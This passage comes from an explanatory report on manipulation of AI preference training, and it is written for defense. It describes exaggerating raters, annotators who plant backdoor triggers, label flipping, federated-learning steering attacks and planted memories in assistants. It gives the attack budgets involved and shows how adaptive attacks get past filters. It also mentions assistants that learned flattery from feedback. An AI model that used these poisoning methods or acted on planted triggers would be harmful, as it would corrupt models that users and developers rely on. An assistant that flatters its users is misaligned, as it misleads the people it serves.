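The damage can be much larger. Suppose ten labelers value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also has a feature nobody cares about, such as bullet points. If the eleventh labeler pretends to love bullet points so much that B is worth 11, B wins by 11 to 10, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01. This requires the system to accept a preference eleven times as strong as anyone else's. A cap on the strength of each person's stated preferences would stop this lie, though not the one in the table.

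### The cost of making lies useless

Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with $k$ labelers can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. With 40 labelers, roughly the number who trained InstructGPT, it can't guarantee more than a fortieth of the achievable average reward.

The proof turns preference training into an election in which the answers are the candidates. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when three or more candidates can win, the only strategyproof voting rule without randomness is a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed voter's favorite. With ten voters, if that voter's favorite is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other nine, while another answer is worth almost 1 to all ten, the dictatorship achieves about a tenth of the possible total value.

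Picking the dictator at random doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose ten people each have a different favorite, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99. A random person's favorite gives an average reward of 0.1, while the shared second choice gives 0.99. The theorem describes such extreme cases, so it doesn't show how much a strategyproof method would lose on ordinary data.

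### A median over each quality

To get around the impossibility result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the assistant can adjust each feature of its answers independently. It must be able to produce any mixture of detail, caution and length, for example. This is a strong assumption, since a very short answer can't contain every caveat. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

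1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their comparisons by maximum likelihood (the MLE in the name).
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the labeler's true weights.
3. Take the median for each feature separately, for every combination of weights in those regions.
4. Choose the policy whose worst result across all these medians is best.

If the estimates were perfect, the assistant would maximize every feature with a positive median weight and minimize every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of the median would matter. A labeler who likes detail could gain nothing by claiming to love it, and claiming to hate it could only hurt them. Exaggerating in the right direction can help everyone a little, because it makes an error in the estimated sign of that labeler's preference less likely.

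With real estimates, a labeler can still gain something by lying, but at most an amount proportional to $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa_i$ is small when the labeler's comparisons give good information about every policy the assistant might adopt. Four times as many comparisons per labeler halve this limit. The loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

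$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Doubling the number of labelers shrinks the first part by about 30%, but it doubles the second part unless each labeler also makes four times as many comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method converges to the best policy as the number of labelers and comparisons grows. That holds only if the median of the labelers' weights approaches the mean, as it does when tastes are spread symmetrically. Otherwise the method can minimize a feature that a large minority badly wants, just as the 20 real dissenters in a group of 50 had no effect on the median.

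### When raters never hesitate

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They also assume that rewards are linear in fixed features, but they find that RLHF on pooled votes approaches a strategyproof voting rule as labelers' choices become deterministic, meaning that each person always picks the answer they prefer.

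They proved that the trained assistant gives each person the same expected benefit as a lottery. For each prompt, the lottery picks a labeler at random and returns the answer that labeler would choose. Voting for the answer you like less can only hurt you, because your vote matters only when the lottery picks you. The proof assumes that people ask the finished assistant the same mix of questions that the labelers judged.

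The two papers agree because the exaggeration in the first paper relies on noisy choices, and the deterministic limit removes the noise. When choices are noisy, how often a labeler picks an answer reveals how strongly they prefer it. A labeler with a true score gap of 1 between two answers picks their favorite 73% of the time, and can exaggerate by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that exaggerating always benefits the labeler, and that exaggerating more always benefits them more. For one of 40 equal labelers, the gain on such a pair is at most 27 percentage points divided by 40, or about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of getting the preferred answer.

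When choices are deterministic, a vote shows only which answer the labeler prefers. In the table above, labeler 1 prefers B whether they are honest or lying. If the two labelers compare only A and B, the lie changes no votes, and the assistant gives each answer half the time.

This protection also lowers the average total reward, from 1 for always giving A to 0.875 for giving each answer half the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss from such a lottery has no upper limit in the worst case, when a few people care strongly and many others lean slightly the other way. The result therefore fits the impossibility theorem. On four datasets of real choices, including comparisons of chatbot answers by 2,387 people, the loss was limited because this pattern of preferences didn't arise.

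The favorable result also depends on how the assistant uses the scores. The lottery works if, when two answers' scores differ by 1, the assistant gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, as the labelers would. In the RLHF formula, this corresponds to $\beta=1$ and a reference model that assigns both answers equal probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the assistant would give the higher-scoring answer more than 99.99% of the time.

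An assistant that almost always gives the top-scoring answer is open to manipulation again, even if no labeler ever hesitates. Suppose three people compare every pair among four answers. Two of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. A reward model trained on these votes ranks answers by their number of wins, a rule known as the Borda count, so A beats B by 8 to 7. If the third person pretends A is the worst, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first with 7. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this gives annotators a reason to misreport.

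### Charging for influence

Payments can give users a reason to report honestly while the system still averages their reports. Park and colleagues have labelers spread probabilities over several answers instead of choosing one, then charge each labeler an amount designed to make honest reporting their best option. One standard approach charges each person for the harm their report does to everyone else.

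In the example with ratings of 0, 0.4 and 1, suppose each person's loss is the squared distance between the result and their ideal. Without the third person, the mean is 0.2 and the other two lose 0.08 in total. If the third person honestly reports 1, the others' total loss rises to 0.22, and the third person pays the difference, 0.14. If they report 2 instead, the others' total loss rises to 0.80 and the payment to 0.72. The third person's payment plus their own loss is 0.43 if they report honestly and 0.76 if they exaggerate.

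Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and charging people for pressing thumbs-up seems unrealistic. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead adjust each labeler's weight over time to favor the most accurate one. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) likewise aims to give truthful workers more influence or payment in the long run. These approaches suit questions with some standard of accuracy, which doesn't exist for preferences such as liking short poems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction as an alternative, which uses payments to draw out honest opinions even when they can't be checked immediately.

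### Where exaggeration becomes an attack

It is often impossible to tell from votes alone whether someone is exaggerating. A person who always picks the answer they slightly prefer may be overstating their preference, or may be reading more carefully than other raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as adopting false weights rather than changing individual votes afterward, partly to distinguish manipulation from the correction of mistakes. Their guarantee therefore doesn't formally cover an attacker who picks particular labels to flip.

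Strategyproofness also does little against an attacker who tells the truth about what they want. The malicious annotator who planted the SUDO backdoor wanted harmful answers after the trigger, so honestly reporting that preference would carry out the attack. A dictatorship, in which one rater decides the outcome, is strategyproof, but an attacker who bribes that rater controls everything. Developers therefore need a separate limit on how much any one rater can change the outcome, whatever that rater's motives.

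Fake accounts defeat strategyproof rules too. If the third person in the opening example adds two fake accounts that also report 1, the median rises from 0.4 to 1. The rule prevents people from gaining by lying about their taste only if each person has one account.

A practical line between exaggeration and attack would therefore depend on how people gain influence. Someone who overstates a real preference through one account is exaggerating with the influence the system gave them, and the developer can make this less rewarding by changing the rule. It would be an attack to invent accounts, take over other people's, or hide a trigger in a prompt, because the system never offered influence by those means. The line is imperfect, since a genuine annotator paid by an advertiser might use only one account and no trigger.

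### What a personal model changes

If each person had a separate model, exaggerating would only make their own answers worse. A user who likes some detail but claims to want an enormous amount would get too much.

Most personalized systems also use other people's data, which can give users a new reason to exaggerate. Suppose a system gives equal weight to a user's own ratings and to the mean of a group of 50. If the user wants 1 and the group's mean is 0, an honest report produces 0.5, while reporting 2 produces about 1. The user isn't trying to influence anyone else, but if ten members do this, the group's mean rises by 0.2, and new members with no ratings get the inflated value. The incentive fades as users build up a history.

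Park and colleagues deal with strategic raters only in their version with a single shared model. Their personalized version still learns a common set of features from everyone's comparisons, so a user could have a reason to distort those features, for example to make the system represent an unusual taste more precisely.

A personal model does even less to restrain activists or companies who care about what other people see. Farhadkhani and colleagues designed an attack that any participant in federated learning can use to steer the shared model. The participant compares the shared model before and after a round and subtracts their own contribution to find the combined effect of everyone else's updates. They then send an update that cancels that effect and moves the model toward their target.

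Under the plain-distance penalty, the attack may settle without giving the participant full control. The participant then ends up pulling directly toward what they really want, as an honest user with a firm opinion would. But Farhadkhani and colleagues cite a result that participants can gain slightly by lying under the geometric median, the rule most closely related to this penalty, when preferences have several dimensions.

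## Which defenses carry over

A defense that works for film ratings or photographs may fail for personal preferences, because many defenses depend on honest people agreeing with one another. The right defense also depends on what the attacker can access. The table gives the smallest attack budget that succeeded in each case.

| Case | Attacker controls | Poison ends up in | People affected | Smallest budget | Outside the laboratory |
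|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shoppers | Ratings and clicks | Shared item vectors | People with similar tastes | 5 accounts, which reached about 4 readers | Fake accounts are common, but the optimized attacks used research data |
| Malicious device in federated learning | Model updates | Shared encoder | Everyone, through their personal models | 1 client of 50, active in every round | Experiments only |
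| Annotator with a trigger | Prompts and labels | Reward model, then the assistant | Anyone who enters the trigger | 0.5% of comparisons for the reward model, and also for the assistant under DPO | Experiments only |
| Label flips | Labels | Reward model or assistant | Everyone | 0.3% of labels | Experiments only |
| Ordinary voter | Prompts and votes | Shared weights | Anyone who asks about the subject | 200 votes among 2,000, in a multiple-choice test | Spammers did this to Gmail's filter, with no public case for a chat model |
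| Honest feedback loop | Nothing | Shared weights | Everyone | No attacker | ChatGPT, Meta's assistant and Cursor |
| Poisoned minority | Votes inside a small group | The group's part of the model | The group, newest members first | 6 accounts in a group of 30, by arithmetic | No experiment on reward models |
| Planted memory | Text that the assistant reads | One user's notes | That user | One sentence | Attempts by 31 companies in 60 days |
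| Exaggerating rater | Their own ratings | Shared model | Everyone | One person, in theory | Common on rating sites |

Success means something very different in each of these attacks. The five fake shoppers changed what roughly four people saw, while flipping 0.3% of labels corrupted a reward model almost every time. For chat assistants, the publicly documented problems are planted memories and bad behavior learned from honest feedback, neither of which requires a fake account or a false label.

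### When the attacker knows the defense

A defense that stops a standard attack can fail once the attacker adapts to it. The table gives success rates for standard and adaptive attacks from tests that included both.

| Defense | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, in federated digit recognition | 9.2% | 70.6% |
| Instruction not to save preferences from documents, on Kimi-K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% |
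| The same kind of instruction, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% |
| CAPTURE's learned memory filter | 11.5% | 24.7% |
| Standard network with the same training labels | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| Replacing a note whenever a newer one contradicts it | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Provenance filter | 20.0% | 22.1% |

In the last four rows, which come from Hossain and colleagues, the attacker could only reword the planted claims, so the last row isn't a real test of the provenance filter.

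The learned filters lost much of their advantage because an attacker with a copy of the filter can search for wording that gets past it. Some other defenses don't depend on secrecy. For example, if a developer counts only one vote per account, an attacker who knows the rule still needs more accounts to cast more votes.

### Rules that treat disagreement as error

Robust aggregation depends on honest contributions resembling one another. This assumption is reasonable for questions with a right answer, such as whether a program runs, but it fails for tastes, where a median can fail to reflect the preferences of two fifths of a group. A developer could still use robust aggregation for the parts of a model on which honest people should agree, and model tastes in the personalized parts.

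Anomaly detection depends on fake users looking different from real ones. In the recommender tests, a detector that caught about 36 of 47 fake users also removed roughly 120 real ones. A detector has even less data in chat feedback, where most answers get only one rating. Account records are a safer basis for suspecting a user than an unusual opinion.

Noise-robust losses depend on errors being random. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents one such loss, DPO-PRO, which allows for uncertainty in the preference labels and penalizes overconfidence. It beat ordinary DPO on noisy labels. But good results on random noise are weak evidence that a loss will withstand an attacker who chooses the errors, as Yang and colleagues found with two earlier losses.

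One of these, DR-DPO, gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits poorly. Against the targeted attack BMP-A with 30% of labels flipped, the model trained with DR-DPO diverged from the clean model by 1.066, compared with 0.289 for ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that as the model fits the false labels, the honest comparisons that contradict them become harder to fit, so DR-DPO gives the honest comparisons less weight.

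Trimming, as in Trim-K, depends on a good estimate of the number of false labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low, and trimming discards honest data if it is too high. Yang and colleagues found that, with the same penalty, trimming the most dangerous pairs instead of random ones lowered the divergence by 0.009 under BMP-A but raised it by almost as much on clean data. Trimming has another drawback for personal models, since a choice between two very different answers may be the most useful feedback a new user has given.

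### A cap on each account

Suppose an attack needs 100 votes. Without a limit, one account can cast them all. If the developer uses at most ten votes from each account, the attacker needs ten accounts. A limit of one vote per account raises that to 100.

A cap of one vote per account also discards honest feedback. If 1,000 people have cast 20 votes each, the developer keeps only 1,000 of the 20,000 votes. A better version gives each account a total weight of 1 and divides it among that account's votes. All 20,000 votes then count, but someone who casts 100 votes has no more influence than someone who casts one.

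A cap suits preference data well because it doesn't require anyone to judge whose taste is legitimate. It needs to cover only the shared part of a system. A person's own model can use all of their votes, since any distortion there affects only them.

Two related defenses have done reasonably well in tests, though neither test used votes on chatbot answers. In federated learning, a tight limit on the size of each update halved the success rate of the BapFL attack. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied a plain-distance penalty that caps each user's influence on a shared model, and it also blocked an attack.

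Capping the votes per account doesn't help much on a subject that nobody else votes on. In the experiments by Hilel and colleagues, no honest users voted against the false claim about the "wag", so 200 accounts with one vote each might work as well as one account with 200 votes. One untested idea is for the developer to require votes from several hundred separate accounts before the shared model learns anything about a subject. This would leave rare interests to personal models.

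### What an account costs

In their survey of recommender attacks, Wang and colleagues list cost, knowledge and the need to avoid detection among the attacker's main constraints. A cap on votes per account means an attacker needs more accounts to gain more influence, so it helps only if accounts are expensive.

Many sites require a code sent to a phone number, but people sell these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index of their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, the typical price is around 50 cents, but it varies by service, country and demand. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents.

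Phone verification alone is a weak barrier. Under a one-vote cap, the codes for a 100-vote attack cost $50 at 50 cents each, or $8 at 8 cents each. Codes for six accounts, enough to shift the group of 30 in the table, cost $3 at the higher price. The attacker also has to make the accounts look active, which probably costs more than the codes.

A developer can make fake accounts more expensive by counting votes only from accounts that are several months old or have paid for the service. Both rules exclude some honest users, and neither stops an attacker who takes over existing accounts. Making accounts more expensive also doesn't prevent planted memories, because the attacker puts the text on a web page and the memory is saved through the victim's own account.

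### User-level differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. Its purpose is to protect secrets, but the same limit restricts an attacker. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply it to all of a user's votes together. A training method $M$ meets the definition if

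$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

for every set of outcomes $O$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one user's data. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stricter limit.

If $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0$, and clean training has a 1% chance of producing some harmful result, one hostile account can raise that chance to at most 1.1%, however many votes it casts. Each additional account multiplies the limit by the same factor, so ten accounts can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. With 47 accounts, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out. At $\varepsilon=1$, this happens with five accounts.

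Privacy for single votes gives a much weaker limit, because $\varepsilon$ grows to $m\varepsilon$ for a user with $m$ votes. One simple way to protect the whole user is to keep each vote with probability $\sigma(\varepsilon/m)$ and flip it otherwise. At $\varepsilon=1$, this keeps 73% of votes from people who vote once, but only 50.25% from people who vote 100 times, which is almost a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues' error bound is then about nine times larger when each person votes 100 times than when each votes once, despite the extra data.

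Zhang and colleagues' method averages the training signal from each user's votes, removes outliers and adds noise. This makes large contributions useful again, and the method beat other private methods on sentiment and summarization tasks. But the outlier step works best when users are similar, so it could remove people with unusual tastes. The privacy guarantee also covers only the votes, because the method treats prompts and answers as public. It wouldn't cover an annotator who hides a trigger in a prompt.

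### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change the result by more than a stated amount. Certified bounds are attractive because they hold even against adaptive attackers, who know the defense. But the stated amount can be too large for the bound to be useful.

The Trim-K guarantee shows this. For a budget of $K$ flips, Yang and colleagues prove that the attacked model's weights end up within a distance $\bar\Delta/\mu$ of the clean model's. Here $\bar\Delta$ bounds the change in the average gradient, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Let $\delta$ now stand for the highest danger score that survives trimming. In their main set-up, with 384 features and $\beta=1$, a budget of 1% of the labels gives

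$$\bar\Delta\ge 0.03\,\delta,\qquad \mu\le\frac{\delta^2}{1536},\qquad \frac{\bar\Delta}{\mu}\ge\frac{46}{\delta}\ge 23$$

because $\delta$ can't exceed 2. This assumes that training can change all 384 weights. In their experiments, flipping 30% of the labels with BMP-A moved ordinary DPO by 30.7. The best distance that this formula can promise for 1% of flips is therefore three quarters of what a very large attack achieved with no defense. The theorem's tighter version requires the clean labels.

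Voting gives a simpler certificate that works for any kind of model. Suppose a developer randomly assigns accounts to 101 groups, trains a reward model on each group, and has the models vote on every pair of answers. Each account can corrupt only one model, so if the vote without an attack would be 70 to 31, an attacker needs at least 20 accounts to change the winner. This bound is calculated rather than found by experiment. The drawbacks are that each model trains on only about 1% of the data and the result always follows the majority's preference.

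Both certificates protect a shared model, but neither bounds the harm to a member of a small group, where a handful of accounts may supply a large part of the data.

### Separate data for each training stage

Using different sources for the example answers and the comparisons carries over well to preferences because it doesn't require people to agree. This defense does require that no attacker can reach both sources, and how much it helps depends on the training method.

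Sanderson and colleagues found that the backdoor needed poison in both stages with PPO, but not with DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen3 1.7B. An attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer to a request that contains the trigger.

| Poisoned refusals in the examples | Poisoned comparisons | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
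| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| None | 2% | 100% |

An attacker who could reach only the comparisons still succeeded completely by poisoning 2% of them. Separating the data therefore raised the number of poisoned records needed for complete success from roughly 450 to about 850, if the comparison set had the 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr used. A company that trains directly on votes with DPO shouldn't rely on this separation.

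### Provenance and safety limits

Checking the provenance of feedback, meaning where it came from, also works when users have different tastes. To check votes, a system must know which accounts are controlled by the same person or group. Checking memories relies on the channel to show who wrote the text, which fails when a user pastes someone else's words.

A safety limit can reduce the damage after a false preference has been stored. In Hossain and colleagues' system, the assistant writes eight candidate answers. One model scores each for how well it suits the user ($r_p$), and another that never receives the stored preferences scores it for risk ($r_s$). The system then chooses

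$$\arg\max_y\ \big(r_p(y)-2\,r_s(y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_s(y)\le 0.35$$

and refuses if every candidate is too risky. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for fit and 0.4 for risk, while B scores 0.5 and 0.1. A false memory could raise A's fit to 3 or to 300, and the system would still exclude it.

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the success rate of attacks that set a user's preferences against safety roughly tripled from 8.0%. The limit also has a drawback, because the share of genuine updates the assistant followed was 4 percentage points lower with it than without it.

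The limit protects only against harms the risk model can recognize. A biased mattress recommendation would score as harmless. An answer that leaves out a carbon monoxide warning might too, unless the developer has trained the risk model to look for missing information.

### Looking inside the reward model

A developer can also try to find out what a reward model has learned to reward. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 64 at a time out of 16,384. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as insults or refusals.

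They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. For each feature $i$, they added up its activity over all the winning answers ($h_i^+$) and all the losing ones ($h_i^-$) and computed

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the most lopsided features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of them. A comparison gets a high safety score if its winner activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than its loser does.

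Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons to show that these scores matter. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's results on a standard test.

| Labels to flip | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Highest safety score | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

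Flipping about 510 chosen preference labels lowered the safety score by 9 points without hurting ordinary chat. The method would therefore also help attackers choose which labels to flip.

There is less evidence that filtering by these scores works as a defense. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring comparisons from the ordinary dataset, which had not been poisoned. Removing 4% raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Flipping 0.5% of labels at random also raised the smaller model's score by almost a point, so part of these gains could be chance.

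The method should work better against its own attack than these results suggest. Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of a comparison's score, so the most damaging flips become the lowest-scoring comparisons in the dataset, and the cleaning step removes those first. This follows from the formula if the features come from a model trained on clean data. An attacker who knew about the check could flip comparisons with middling scores instead, but the attack would be somewhat less effective.

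Cleaning also depends on knowing which features are bad. People largely agree on that for safety, but not for preferences such as brevity or caveats. Reading the list of lopsided features could still help with preferences, because a reviewer might notice a feature for one company's name. The reviewer would probably miss a trigger, because it is in the prompt and so appears equally with the winning and losing answers.

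### Release tests

A release test catches poison only if its prompts elicit the poisoned behavior and the test measures that behavior. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and ordinary prompts rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts.

The feedback data would be a better source of test prompts. An attacker who poisons 0.5% of the records puts the trigger in one prompt out of 200. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about five triggers, with a 99% chance of at least one. The developer could run the same sample through the old and new versions of the model and have people read the answers that changed most. This check is an inference from the arithmetic. A federated server couldn't run it because it never receives the prompts.

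Attacks without a trigger require larger samples to detect. A developer needs about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that mentions of a brand have risen from 1% of answers to 2%. The developer also has to be counting mentions of that brand already.

The results of Sanderson and colleagues also support testing the finished assistant as well as each training stage. For personalized models, the test should include the user-specific parts of the model for some typical users, because a poisoned encoder like BapFL's causes harm through those parts. Reporting results separately for each group of users would show losses that an average hides.

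### Rollback and unlearning

Restoring an earlier version of the model is practical, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o showed, but it discards what the model has since learned from honest users. It also requires the earlier version to be clean, and OpenAI's may not have been.

Unlearning removes the effect of particular data from a model and keeps the rest. The reliable way to do this is to retrain without the suspect votes, starting from a version of the model saved before they arrived. Suppose a company saves a version every day and finds on day 30 that an attack began on day 20. It can go back to the version from day 19 and repeat 11 days of training without the fake accounts' votes.

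The cleaned data may still contain traces of the attack. After day 20, honest users were voting on answers from a poisoned model, and some of those answers may have become training examples. OpenAI's goblins spread to a later model in a similar way. The developer therefore needs to record which model version produced each answer. It also needs to know which votes came from the same account. Removing user IDs before training loses that information, but replacing each ID with a random code would keep it without naming anyone.

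Further training on clean data takes fewer resources and sometimes works. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, a round of DPO on clean data suppressed a backdoor planted through the example answers. A backdoor planted during DPO was harder to remove and persisted through training with a poisoned reward model.

Personal data are much easier to repair. A developer can delete a user's vector and fit a new one to their remaining comparisons, or delete a false note. CAPTURE checks its own explanations by regenerating an answer without one of the notes it used and measuring how much the answer changes. Running this check on past conversations might show which advice a false note had affected.

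### What to adopt first

For a system that trains on votes, the best defenses to start with are those that don't require judging anyone's taste. Filters and robust losses come last because they can harm minorities and sometimes do worse than no defense.

| Order | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the account, time and model version behind each vote, and keep old versions | Rollback has worked in practice, but the value of the records is inferred |
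| 2 | Cap each account's total weight in the shared model, and make accounts costly | Tested for related caps in federated learning, inferred for votes |
| 3 | Use different people for example answers and comparisons | Tested, with good results for PPO and weak ones for DPO |
| 4 | Keep a safety reward that votes can't change | Meta has used one, but its value against attackers is inferred |
| 5 | Test the finished assistant on prompts from the feedback data, group by group | Inferred |
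| 6 | Have people review suspicious accounts and reward-model features | Tested on chosen flips and ordinary data, inferred for planted poison |
| 7 | Add trimming or a robust loss if the earlier steps aren't enough | Tested on simplified models, with mixed results |

A system that stores memories needs its defenses in a different order, because one sentence can be enough to poison it and a cap on accounts does nothing to prevent that. The safety limit comes first because it still works when every check on incoming memories has failed.

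| Order | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a safety limit that no memory can change | Tested in simulation |
| 2 | Have the assistant list the essential points before it receives the user's notes | Tested, and helped in four of five models |
| 3 | Record whether the user typed a passage, pasted it or followed a link | Tested for broad channels, inferred for these finer ones |
| 4 | Ask the user before saving a lasting preference from outside text | Tested with simulated answers |
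| 5 | Quarantine doubtful claims until more evidence arrives | Tested in simulation as part of CAPTURE |
| 6 | Link copied notes to their source, so that deleting one removes them all | Copying measured, remedy inferred |

If a company also trains its shared model on users' memories, a planted note can affect other people. Those memories should also go through the vote system's checks, starting with the cap on each account. This recommendation is an inference, and the cap would help only while few users have the same false note. A button on a popular website could plant the note in thousands of genuine accounts.
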